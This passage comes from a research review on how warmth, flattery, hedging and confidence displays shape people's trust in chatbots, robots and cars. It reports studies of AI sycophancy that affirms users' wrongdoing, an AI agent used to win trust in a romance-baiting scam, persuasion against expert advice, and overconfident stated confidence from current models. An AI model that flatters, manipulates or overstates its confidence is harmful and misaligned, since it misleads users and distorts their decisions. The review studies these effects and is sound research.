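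The two factors could also arise because people answer favourable and unfavourable statements differently whatever the subject, even if they hold a single attitude. The emotion questionnaire has the same split between pleasant and unpleasant words, so it can't rule this out. Still, reporting two scores requires no extra questions and keeps information that is lost in the average.

Of the three questionnaires, this one has the strongest published support for use with AI, provided researchers score trust and distrust separately. Trust ratings clearly differed between the good systems and the bad ones, but a car that ignores a pedestrian is easy to judge. The videos don't show whether ratings would also differ between a pill robot that makes three errors in a hundred and one that makes three in a thousand.

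### Whether warmth or competence predicts trust better

The largest direct comparison comes from China. In *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,187 adults aged 18 to 60 in autumn 2023, with quotas to match the population by region, age and sex. They measured trust in AI and 19 factors that might explain it, including privacy protection, transparency and familiarity.

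Warmth had the highest correlation with trust, at 0.63, followed by competence at 0.60. Alone, warmth would account for about 40% of the variation in trust and competence for 36%. Together they accounted for 47%, and including all 19 factors raised this only to 57%. Trust also rose more with competence among people who saw AI as warm.

The lead for warmth is small, and it doesn't show that a friendly tone increases trust. Li and colleagues define warmth as the perceived intention to promote a person's interests, which is closer to what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence than to a friendly tone. The trust items Li and colleagues use also describe a high degree of trust, with statements such as "I am willing to allow AI to make all decisions". Anyone who fully agrees with that probably trusts AI too much, so a factor that predicts high scores may be predicting overtrust.

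In a later study, *Humans perceive warmth and competence in large language models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 207 Chinese users to describe these models in a few words. About 38% of the words concerned competence and 13% warmth. In a separate rating task, "trustworthy" and "patient" grouped with words such as "intelligent" and "efficient", although patience usually counts as warmth in a person.

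Wu and colleagues then asked 178 users to rate a model they knew. The figures below are standardised, so they show how strongly each quality predicted an attitude when the other stayed constant:

| Attitude | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to keep using the model | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Liking the model | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The liking questions included whether the model was "kind" and "polite", so part of the link between liking and warmth comes from asking nearly the same thing twice. The result for continued use has no such overlap, but people may want to use a model again without trusting its answers.

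In one large survey, trust is slightly more strongly linked to warmth than to competence, while competence better predicts whether people want to keep using a language model. This may be because people care most about a machine's intentions when its interests could conflict with theirs, as in Coins. Users of a language model may take its helpfulness for granted and ask mainly whether it can do the job. This would also fit the Chinese survey, where competence mattered more when AI seemed warm, but Wu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their data and didn't find it.

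Neither survey can establish whether people trust AI because it seems well-intentioned or credit it with good intentions because they already trust it. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing how warm a system seems, as *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) did in a trust game with 400 US residents.

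## Experiments with people: warm and human-like presentation

Researchers test whether warmth causes trust by randomly assigning people to a warm or plain version of a machine, then comparing how much they trust it or what they do with its output. Changing only the warmth is hard, because a friendlier reply may also be longer, easier to read or more likely to agree with the user.

### Cars and robots

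In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and the rest had a comparable self-driving car with a name, Iris, and a woman's voice. People trusted Iris most, as measured by their ratings, behaviour and physical signs of stress. The name and voice did not affect how well the car drove, so they raised trust without giving people any evidence that the car deserved it.

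People can also put too much trust in a robot that shows no warmth. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room. For about half of them, it made an obvious mistake on the way. Smoke then filled the corridor, an alarm sounded, and the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had just seen it fail. The robot had no face or kind voice, but it carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide. Some participants may have guessed that the fire was staged, and the experiment didn't compare the robot with a warmer or colder one.

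Kulms and Kopp (2018) varied a computer partner's warmth and competence directly in *A Social Cognition Perspective on Human–Computer Trust*. People played a cooperative puzzle game with a partner that was either selfish or unselfish, and either good or bad at the puzzle. They judged its warmth by its unselfishness and its competence by its play. Players trusted the unselfish partner more, and perceived warmth statistically accounted for much of the link between unselfishness and trust. Warmth in this study meant giving something up for the player, which a friendly greeting doesn't involve.

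In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, Christoforakos and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments, one varying a robot's competence and the other its warmth. Both qualities raised trust. Making the robot more human-like had no direct effect on trust, in contrast to the result with Iris. According to a 2025 University of Glasgow thesis, human-like design is risky when a system's reliability is low.

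### Competence against warmth in a chatbot

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared the two qualities in one chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. The 115 participants, mostly young adults from Los Angeles, each talked to the chatbot about biology, US history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships.

Fifty-eight of the participants used a chatbot whose hidden instructions set its warmth and competence each to low, medium or high, giving nine combinations. They had two exchanges with each combination and then rated it on seven-point scales. The other 57 used chatbots that differed in cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling).

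The table gives the change in average ratings between the lowest and highest setting:

| Quality | Trust | Usefulness | Human-likeness | Closeness to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | +3.02 | No clear effect | +0.41 |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +0.53 | +1.31 | +0.76 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.87 | +0.37 | +0.24 |
| Affective empathy | No clear effect | No clear effect | +0.49 | +0.27 |

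Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, even though the instructions raised perceived warmth (by 2.83 points) almost as much as perceived competence (by 2.97).

Raising the chatbot's competence from low to medium increased trust by 1.97 points, but raising it from medium to high added only another 0.34. People barely distinguished a decent chatbot from a very good one. Lee and See would call this poor resolution at the upper end of competence, where most commercial systems compete.

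Raising the chatbot's competence from low to high also made it seem 0.86 points warmer, and raising its warmth made it seem 0.40 points more competent. Part of warmth's small effect on trust may therefore have come from people thinking the friendlier chatbot was more competent.

The empathy results fit this explanation. Cognitive empathy raised both perceived competence and trust. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem 1.31 points warmer but had no clear effect on perceived competence or trust. Perhaps people trusted a chatbot that understood them because understanding is a skill, but could not judge its answers by whether it seemed to share their feelings.

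The chatbot seemed more human when it was warm and when participants talked with it about personal topics. Participants who discussed relationships or lifestyle rated it 4.09 for human-likeness, compared with 3.32 for those who discussed history or biology, but the two groups trusted it about equally. Kadambi and colleagues also suggest that a very friendly but incompetent chatbot seemed less human. The evidence for this is weak, because the combined effect of warmth and competence on human-likeness was not statistically significant (p = 0.154).

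The results are fairly encouraging for calibration, since people's trust depended mostly on how competent the chatbot seemed, and competence matters for getting a good answer. But the study didn't measure how often the chatbot was right, and a prompt can make a reply sound capable without making it correct. The study also asked people how much they trusted the chatbot but didn't observe whether they acted on a mistake.

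Warmth may matter more when the machine could take something from the user, as in the Coins game. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had 400 US residents play a trust game, in which a player decides how much money to pass to a partner, who can return some of it or keep it all. Participants trusted AI agents less when the agents seemed low in warmth.

### A friendly style and wrong answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, observed how people responded to a chatbot's mistakes. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and it was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. For the mirror question, the chatbot's right answer would be bottlenose dolphins and its wrong answer would be Asian elephants.

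Half of the design varied style, with each participant seeing either neutral or warm answers throughout. The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones, so the facts stayed the same. They opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and closed with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warm version 5.66 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly warm.

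Participants could check the answers however they liked. Each question had a web search button, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Participants earned a bonus of £0.10 per question.

The main results compare the warm style with the neutral one, so an odds ratio of 2 means the warm style doubled the odds of the outcome. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if style had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

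| Outcome | Effect in log-odds | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 0.72 | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 0.66 | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| Agreed with the chatbot, all questions | 0.47 | 1.6 | 0.077 |
| Chose the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 | 0.347 |
| Chose the right answer, all questions | 0.18 | 1.2 | 0.225 |

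The first row implies that someone who accepts 40% of a neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about 58% of a warm one's, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 72%. The invented requirement for a medicine robot allowed a warm voice to raise acceptance of wrong reminders by at most 5 percentage points. The chatbot's estimated increase is about 18 points, so its style would fail such a test.

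Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong. However, the two effects, 0.72 and 0.66, were nearly the same size, and each had a standard error of about a third of a point. The p-value was just below 0.05 for wrong answers and just above it for correct ones. These results suggest that the warm style made people somewhat more willing to agree with whatever the chatbot said, not only with its wrong answers.

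Whether such a shift does harm depends on how reliable the system is. Suppose, with invented starting rates, that people accept 70% of a neutral chatbot's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Applying the estimates from the quiz, a warm style would raise these to about 82% and 58%. The table shows what would change over 100 answers:

| Accuracy of the chatbot | Extra right answers accepted | Extra wrong answers accepted |
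|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 97% | 12 | 0.5 |

Warmth mostly increases overreliance on the less accurate chatbot and mostly reduces underreliance on the more accurate one. This may explain the Glasgow thesis's warning about human-like design and low reliability. The calculation doesn't settle whether warmth helps users of the pill robot, which is also right 97% of the time, because swallowing one wrong heart tablet may do more harm than sending back a dozen right ones. It also assumes that a warm chatbot is as accurate as a neutral one. That was true in the quiz, where both gave the same answers, but training a model to be warm can make it less accurate.

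The experiment found no clear effect of warmth on checking. People seemed to have fixed habits, as 82 of the 199 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. But the estimated effect of warmth on opening such sites was too imprecise to settle whether warmth makes people check less. It is compatible with either a large reduction in checking or a considerable increase.

Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and they disagreed about whether it was a good sign. Yazan and colleagues take this as evidence that warmth works subconsciously, but the evidence is weak because people leave many things out of a short written answer. Their statistical model adjusts for some ratings that participants gave after seeing the chatbot's answers, including how difficult they thought each question was for it. If warmth changed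 those ratings, the adjustment could make warmth's effect look larger or smaller than it was.

### When nobody has the right answer

The same three researchers then ran a larger experiment in which similar warmth seemed to backfire. In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people in the UK read about Harborview, an invented city threatened by floods. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for the risks of a new barrier system, which would leave less money for other services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

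They then talked to an AI assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same counterarguments with everyone, but its presentation varied in two ways. The warm assistant added greetings, praise and emojis. The tailored one explained its points with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Each participant talked to an assistant with one of these features, both or neither. Afterwards, everyone decided again.

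| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain assistant lowered confidence in the experts most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring made it 7 to 8 points less persuasive, after adjusting for differences between participants. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one, and the 3.6-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

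Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations, all untested. Praise may have made people suspect that the assistant wanted to win them over. Earlier research found that emojis can make a writer seem less competent in formal settings, and a flood budget is a formal subject. Tailoring made answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. A sudden mention of someone's hobbies may also have seemed odd from a neutral assistant but natural from a chatty one, which would explain why the two features worked better together.

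People's decisions did not follow the same pattern as their confidence. With each of the four assistants, more than half of the people who had initially approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and the differences between assistants were small enough to be due to chance. The assistants may still differ in influence, because with only about 70 initial approvers in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of 10 percentage points or more.

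Every participant talked to an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have changed their minds just from being asked twice. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected the budget switched to approving it, which suggests that the assistants' arguments caused most of the changes of mind. Neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer, so participants who followed the assistant relied on it, but we can't say they relied on it too much.

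Participants' trust in the assistant also didn't always match their behavior. Neither warmth nor tailoring clearly changed how much they trusted it. Participants who said they knew more about AI gave lower scores on one of the two trust scales, yet they were more likely to reject the budget. Yazan and colleagues call that scale "competent trust", but its three items are about whether the assistant is honest, is unbiased and has integrity. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this is integrity, not ability, so the scores can't be compared directly with ratings of a chatbot's competence in other studies.

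### Flattery

A chatbot can please its users by agreeing with them as well as by sounding friendly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies "social sycophancy", where a model approves of the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting what the user says, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

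They first compared 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with humans, and report that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure is in percentage points, although the wording suggests a ratio. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gives the detailed counts. The models' rates there run from 77% to 94% and average about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high.

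The 49% also appears to be an average of three figures that measure different things:

| Material | Models' endorsement rate | Human rate | Figure used |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 87% | 39% | 48 |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts | 51 |
| Statements describing harmful or dishonest acts | 47% | No human comparison | 47 |

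The first row is the fairest comparison, but even its rates cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. They exclude 69% of the human replies and between 57% and 86% of the models'. As a share of all replies, clear approval was about 12% for humans and 40% for DeepSeek, but only 11% for Mistral-7B and 12% for Qwen. Most of the models still approved more often than people did, but the size of the gap depends heavily on whether the excluded replies are counted.

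Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma and read a reply that either defended or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a live chatbot for eight turns. Ratings used a seven-point scale, and the table shows how much higher or lower they were after flattery than after criticism:

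| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also preferred the flattering replies. In the first and third experiments, flattery raised trust in the model's capability by 6 to 8% and trust in its integrity by 6 to 9%, as measured by the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. It also raised willingness to return for similar advice by 13%. In the imagined dilemmas, where most people on Reddit had judged the user to be wrong, participants trusted the model more the further its advice was from that judgment.

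The replies also affected what participants in the imagined dilemmas then wrote to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

Tone had much less influence than agreement did. In the first experiment, half of the replies were warm and human-like and the other half were neutral and machine-like. Style had no clear effect on whether people felt they were right or wanted to make amends. In the regression, though, flattery appeared to raise trust in the model's integrity by about 0.6 points in the machine-like style and hardly at all in the warm one. Perhaps people found approval from a neutral source more convincing, but the result only just reached significance and needs to be replicated.

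In the live chat, both versions of the chatbot were told to be polite, respectful and empathic. The flattering one was also told to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as unjustified. The difference in trust therefore came from what the chatbots said about the user rather than from how warmly they said it.

One weakness of the design is that the comparison chatbot was instructed to take the other side rather than stay neutral, so some of the gain in trust may reflect how much people dislike being told off. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral version was hard to build because participants often read neutral replies as approval. A useful middle version might ask what the other person felt before taking a side. In the live chats, the flattering model mentioned the other person's point of view much less often than the critical one.

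The second experiment also tested the effect of labels. Participants read the same AI-written replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants trusted the writer more, by 0.56 points for capability and 1.09 points for integrity, and thought the advice was better. But flattery influenced participants' judgment of the dilemma about equally under either label. Labeling advice as AI-written may therefore lower the ratings people give without reducing its influence on them. This supports the doubt about whether disclosure rules can reduce overreliance, at least for advice about personal conflicts.

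In that experiment, flattery had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, both in strengthening their belief that they were right and in reducing their willingness to repair the relationship. This suggests that a machine's approval is riskier for users who think of it as an impartial judge than for those who think of it as a friend taking sides.

### Deliberate misuse

Criminals can use warmth to steal money. In a romance-baiting scam, someone builds an affectionate relationship by text over several weeks and then pressures the victim into a false investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2026) tested whether a language model could do the trust-building part of the scam. For a week, participants exchanged messages with human operators and with an AI agent, without knowing that one of them was a machine. They trusted the agent more, and 46% complied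 with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators.

The experiment compared a warm machine with people but not with a cold machine, so it can't show how much of the result came from warmth. The agent may simply have replied faster or remembered more than the people did. The experiment does show that affectionate text from a machine can lead people to act without sensing anything wrong. Telling victims that they are talking to a machine would help, since they mistake it for a person, but a scammer won't tell them.

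### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to disagree about whether warmth increases trust, but they used the word for several different things:

| Experiment | What made the machine warm | Was there a right answer? | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulms and Kopp | Unselfish play | Yes, good or bad moves | More trust |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Instructions to be friendly | Yes for some topics | Slightly more trust, much more human-likeness |
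| Yazan and colleagues, quiz | Praise and emojis | Yes | More agreement |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | Praise and emojis | No | Less persuasion without tailoring, no clear change in decisions |
| Cheng and colleagues | Human-like, emotional style | Only the view of most people on Reddit | No clear change in judgments |

An unselfish partner gives the user evidence of its intentions, at least within the game, while an emoji does not. It is therefore reasonable for people to trust an unselfish partner more and to be unmoved by an emoji. Much of the apparent disagreement between experiments disappears once one separates warm conduct from a warm manner. Flattery fits neither category, because it pleases users as warmth does but also changes the content of the advice.

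This doesn't explain why the quiz and the flood budget gave different results, since both used praise and emojis, but the tasks differed more than the styles did. In the quiz, the chatbot offered a fact and had nothing obvious to gain if people accepted it. In the flood scenario, it argued against experts and ended its replies by encouraging people to reconsider. People may find "Great question" friendly when it comes from a source of facts, but calculating when it comes from someone trying to change their minds.

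The two experiments also measured different things, and their results for what people did conflict less than they seem to. Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer in the quiz, though the true increase could be as small as 8%. In the flood scenario, among people whose assistant didn't tailor its answers, the counts fit anything from a halving of the odds of switching to a rise of about 70%. A moderate increase, such as 50%, would fit both experiments. The clear conflict is between agreement in the quiz and confidence in the experts in the flood scenario, and that confidence is an attitude rather than an action.

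Researchers who record only ratings could therefore miss effects on what people do, or report effects that don't change their decisions. Most of the evidence that competence matters more than warmth comes from ratings. Kadambi and colleagues provide good evidence that competence is the stronger cause of stated trust in a chatbot that supplies information. The games suggest that warmth, in the sense of good intentions, has a larger role when a partner can keep the user's money or points. Neither result shows how often people will accept the occasional mistakes of a competent, friendly system. An experiment to measure that would have to vary both the system's manner and its error rate, and count the errors people accept.

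## Experiments with people: showing confidence and admitting limits

Even a system that is usually right needs a way to show people which of its answers to check. The pill robot could display "62%" beside the tablet or say "I'm not sure this is the right one." A car can show a light or gauge on the dashboard, and a drone can warn its operator as she assigns it a task it does badly. A robot can also use its movements to show that a cup is too heavy for it. These signals can fail if the uncertainty they convey doesn't match the system's errors or if the user doesn't act on them.

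### Calibration error

Calibration error measures how far a system's stated confidence is from its success rate. A tester groups tasks by the confidence the system stated, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps so that larger groups count for more. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent attempts 300 tasks:

| The agent says | Tasks | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
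| "90% sure" | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15 points |
| "60% sure" | 100 | 58 | 58% | 2 points |

calibration error = (200 × 15 + 100 × 2) / 300 ≈ 10.7 points

The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so an agent that was underconfident by the same amounts would have the same error. Stated confidence can also have a low error and still be useless. The agent succeeded on 208 of 300 tasks, so if it had said "69% sure" every time, its error would have been close to zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to choose which tasks to check.

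Researchers therefore also measure how well stated confidence ranks successes above failures. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The invented agent scores 0.59.

The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and ranking, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The agent scores 0.221. It would have scored 0.213 by saying "69%" every time, so its overconfidence raises the score more than the little information in its numbers lowers it. A user who knew the agent's record could correct for this by reading "90%" as 75% and "60%" as 58%, which brings the score down to 0.206.

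### What people read into an answer

Chatbot users usually see no confidence score and have to judge a model's confidence from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about confidence is lost this way. They had 301 people in the United States read questions with explanations from models that are now several generations old, including GPT-3.5, and estimate the chance that each model's answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer internally, which participants didn't see.

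The models' internal probabilities had ranking scores of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.59 to 0.60 for people's estimates. So the models' probabilities contained information about likely errors that was missing from their explanations.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose clearly at each step, which is good evidence that they notice hedges. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer who follows a hedge with a long explanation may therefore cancel part of the hedge's effect.

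Steyvers and colleagues had not matched these phrases to the models' internal confidence, so they simulated the match by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. In the simulation, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. People had chosen the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%. Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one, because they had only their own knowledge and the model's explanation to go on.

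A hedge is more useful to people who can look things up. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) builds on an experiment run in 2023, in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal hedge did. In that experiment, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most of them also saw answers from an AI search tool, which was right on four of the eight. In two of the groups, half of the tool's answers included a hedge.

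| What participants saw | Agreed with the tool | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but..." on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "There is uncertainty, but..." on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI tool | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedge had a statistically clear effect on agreement and accuracy. It also lowered people's willingness to depend on the tool, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, although their beliefs about its qualities barely changed. A company that tracks how much customers like its product might therefore remove the version that helped them most. People without the tool did at least as well as any group that had it, probably because 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers.

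Villavicencio and colleagues used a similar task to test displays with numbers. Their 192 participants, in four groups of 48, all saw the same AI answers. One group saw no uncertainty display. The others saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on each uncertain word.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Clicked a source link |
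|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | No clear change |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% | No clear change |

No display made people more accurate. Highlighting words made them agree with the AI more, and scoring each step made them check less, including by searching the web. Perhaps a detailed display of uncertainty makes people feel that someone has already done the checking.

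These results are discouraging for displays as developers might build them today, but they are weaker evidence about accurate ones. The scores came from GPT-4o mini, an older and often overconfident model, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select answers with good scores. The displays also differed in how the software calculated uncertainty, so we can't attribute the differences in results to the level of detail alone.

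People therefore do pay attention to hedges written as plain first-person sentences, at least in short experiments. The complaint that people ignore hedges applies more to a bare score, which participants saw but apparently didn't use. No participant saw the same hedge every day for a year, and people may come to ignore a phrase that appears constantly, as they do a standard disclaimer.

### When a hedge costs more than it saves

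Hedges can also make people reject right answers. The 2023 experiment offers a way to estimate this cost, because the researchers attached hedges without regard to whether an answer was right. In an exploratory analysis, they compared participants' accuracy on answers with and without a hedge:

| Hedge | When the tool was right | When the tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but..." | 92.2% fell to 89.2% | 43.6% rose to 52.0% |
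| "There is uncertainty, but..." | 94.8% fell to 83.1% | 32.8% rose to 48.0% |

The impersonal hedge led to a loss of 11.7 points when the tool was right and a gain of 15.2 when it was wrong. If a share a of the hedged answers is right, the hedge breaks even when 11.7 × a = 15.2 × (1 − a), so a ≈ 57%. The same calculation gives about 74% for the first-person hedge. These thresholds are rough because the underlying estimates are imprecise, but they explain why random hedges could help at all. The tool was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people doubt its answers was helpful.

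Whether the impersonal hedge helps people depends on the accuracy of the hedged answers, not of the system as a whole. If a system that is right 97% of the time hedged 100 answers at random, people would lose about 11 correct answers where the system was right and gain only half a correct answer where it was wrong. If it instead hedged 100 answers of which only 40 were right, they would lose about 5 where it was right and gain about 9 where it was wrong.

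The objection that hedging causes underreliance holds for systems that hedge everything, but it is a poor reason to remove hedges from answers that are likely to be wrong. The break-even point rises with the harm a wrong answer can do, so a robot that brings heart tablets should express doubt even when its chance of being right is well above 57%.

### Gauges and warnings

Older research on aircraft suggests that a confidence display works better when it is updated as conditions change. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* reports a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots made more accurate decisions about ice on the aircraft when they saw updated confidence values than when they saw one overall reliability figure.

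Showing uncertainty in automated driving has had mixed effects on trust. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes one experiment in which a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty raised trust and awareness of the situation. In another, by Helldin and colleagues, abstract bars made people trust the car less but take control sooner. The bars may have been the more useful display, because a driver who takes over sooner has more time to prevent an accident. Abstract symbols don't show what the uncertainty is about, so some designers have tried projecting it onto the view of the road.

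A reliability gauge can be accurate and up to date but still useless. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), participants looked for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, they could leave the inspection to the drone or examine a road image themselves. They had read that people average 75% accuracy on the task. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, once a thunderstorm began. The storm was dark and loud, and a gauge on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

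Some participants had only the gauge. The others also received a "trust calibration cue", a signal meant to make them reconsider their trust. The software watched what each person chose, and gave the cue when someone relied on the drone in the storm after already doing so at one of the previous two checkpoints. It compared four kinds of cue:

| What participants received | Images inspected by hand, good weather | Images inspected by hand, storm | Correct results, storm |
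|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge only | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Gauge and red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Gauge and falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Gauge and a drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Gauge and "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The small change in the gauge-only group could easily be due to chance. All four cues made people inspect more images themselves, and the written warning worked best. The cartoon eyes had a much smaller effect, even though they were the most human-like cue.

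Accuracy probably improved, although the differences in correct results were not statistically significant. Participants' own inspections in the storm were right about 88% of the time, so inspecting 63% of images by hand instead of 22% should raise accuracy by about 16 points. The observed rise was 12 points. With only 18 to 29 people in each group, a gain of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

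It is harder to say whether the cue changed anyone's trust, because "This choice might not be a good idea" comes close to an instruction, and people may have just obeyed it. Okamura and Yamada also tested only overtrust, and they excluded 78 of the 194 people who started because those people had steered the drone off course and didn't finish enough of the task. The biggest practical difficulty with the method is that the software has to detect when the person would do better than the machine. The researchers knew this in advance because they controlled the weather, but a pill robot that can't distinguish a dim image from a clear one would never give the warning.

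Later systems also try to predict whether a cue will help. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes one called Pred-RC, which predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine and uses that to decide when to show the machine's confidence. This could reduce the constant monitoring that a gauge requires.

### Robots that act out what they cannot do

When a robot fails, people may not know what it was trying to do or why it failed. If its hand closes around a heavy cup and then stops, the cause could be the weight, a flat battery or a software crash. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed movements that show both the robot's goal and the reason it failed.

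The software starts from the point where the robot's hand can't go any further. It then searches for a movement that keeps the hand still while the elbow, shoulder and base move in the direction the hand would have gone. The robot keeps hold of the heavy cup and lifts its elbow, like a person straining at a suitcase. When a shelf won't budge, the whole robot leans forward. Two preliminary studies with 60 people each found that the movement was clearest when the robot made the attempt quickly, returned more slowly and repeated it.

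In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw these expressive movements, and half saw the robot simply repeat the failed action. In the first group, 95% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% in the second. The first group also ranked the correct cause higher among five options, giving it an average rank of 1.98, compared with 3.02 in the second group.

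People who then compared both robots found the expressive one more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it, although neither robot could do the task. The extra trust may be deserved, because people can help a robot more easily when they know what is wrong. But Kwon and colleagues didn't test whether people became better at predicting which other tasks the robot would fail at, which calibration would require. Their method also covers only tasks in which the robot's hand can't move where it should, so the pill robot would need words or a light to show that its camera image is blurred.

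### Whether current models' numbers are true

A display of confidence is only as accurate as the model's underlying confidence estimate, and results from 2026 vary widely by model and task. Several researchers asked models to state their confidence as a number, then checked their answers. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, used questions about charts. *EarthRecord* (2026) used agents that answer questions about land change from satellite records, some by calculation and some by reading a map.

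| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |
| Charts | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |
| Charts | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 97% |
| Land, by calculation | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 94% |
| Land, by calculation | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol | 88% | 94% |
| Land, from a map | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 63% | 79% |
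| Land, from a map | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol | 77% | 80% |
| Land, from a map | Google's Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 66% |

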